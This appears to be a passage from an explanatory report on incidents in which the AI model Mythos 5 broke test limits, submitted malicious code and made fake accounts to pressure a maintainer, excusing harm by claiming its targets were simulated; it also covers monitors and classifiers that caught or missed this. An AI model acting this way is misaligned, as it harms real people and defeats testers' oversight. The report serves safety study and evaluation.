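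Other safeguards depended less on the model's account. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run when a model tries to leave its test environment, reliably caught the behaviour. A classifier from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

### A similar incident at the AI Security Institute

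In July 2026, Mythos 5 also attacked real people during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This time, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. The model exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

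Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. At other times it gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5's were particularly prominent.

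They also edited a summary of the model's earlier actions to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, an explicit notice had stopped the original upload. The two tasks differed, and the position of the information may also have mattered. Anthropic's notice came immediately before the decision, and its reminders about scope had much less effect when they came a few turns earlier.

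Both organisations' simulated tests have the same weakness, because a model that calls its surroundings simulated is right. In Anthropic's own version, which set an impossible task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but claimed that the people were bots or actors. It never took such an action while saying that both were real. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs.

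Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Otherwise, a model that habitually gives this excuse could appear safe in every test.

### Error, bias or indifference

The most charitable reading is that Mythos 5 made a sincere mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* comes close to this view, describing an environment that accidentally misled a model, which then defended the false premise against contrary evidence. The prompt ruled out internet access, and Mythos 5 had practised on many simulated websites during training. Anthropic suggests that such training may lead models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. The model also abandoned its original plan after an explicit notice that the target was real, which fits this reading.

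But a simple mistake does not explain why the model acknowledged danger less often as the evidence grew, or why it did so more often when it expected privacy. Biased reasoning better explains the decline as evidence grew, and also why separate instances recognised evidence that the original had explained away. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. A biased belief can still be sincere, so the model could have convinced itself that the internet was simulated and then acted on that belief.

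Mythos 5's training gives some further support to this reading. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated, which was true in those cases. Anthropic had also left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. It later tested a version trained with a wider set of these tasks. That version scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake, although it has not found a single cause of the bias.

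Indifference would mean that Mythos 5 continued because it did not care whether the harm was real. The strongest evidence for this comes from AISI, where the model attacked despite saying real people would suffer. In Anthropic's transcript, it also reasoned five times that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, but never while it was considering a harmful action. Before releasing the model, Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly, and that its activations indicated it was aware of crossing a line as it did so. But complete indifference is hard to reconcile with the explicit notice, because a model that did not care would have had no reason to look for a simulated alternative.

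The evidence best fits a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5 seems to have responded when it was nearly certain that a target was real, at least when it had just received the information, but not when it considered this only possible. An observer can fault this without settling what Mythos 5 believed, because it at one point estimated a 5% chance that it was dealing with a real organisation's systems and continued without running any systematic test to find out.
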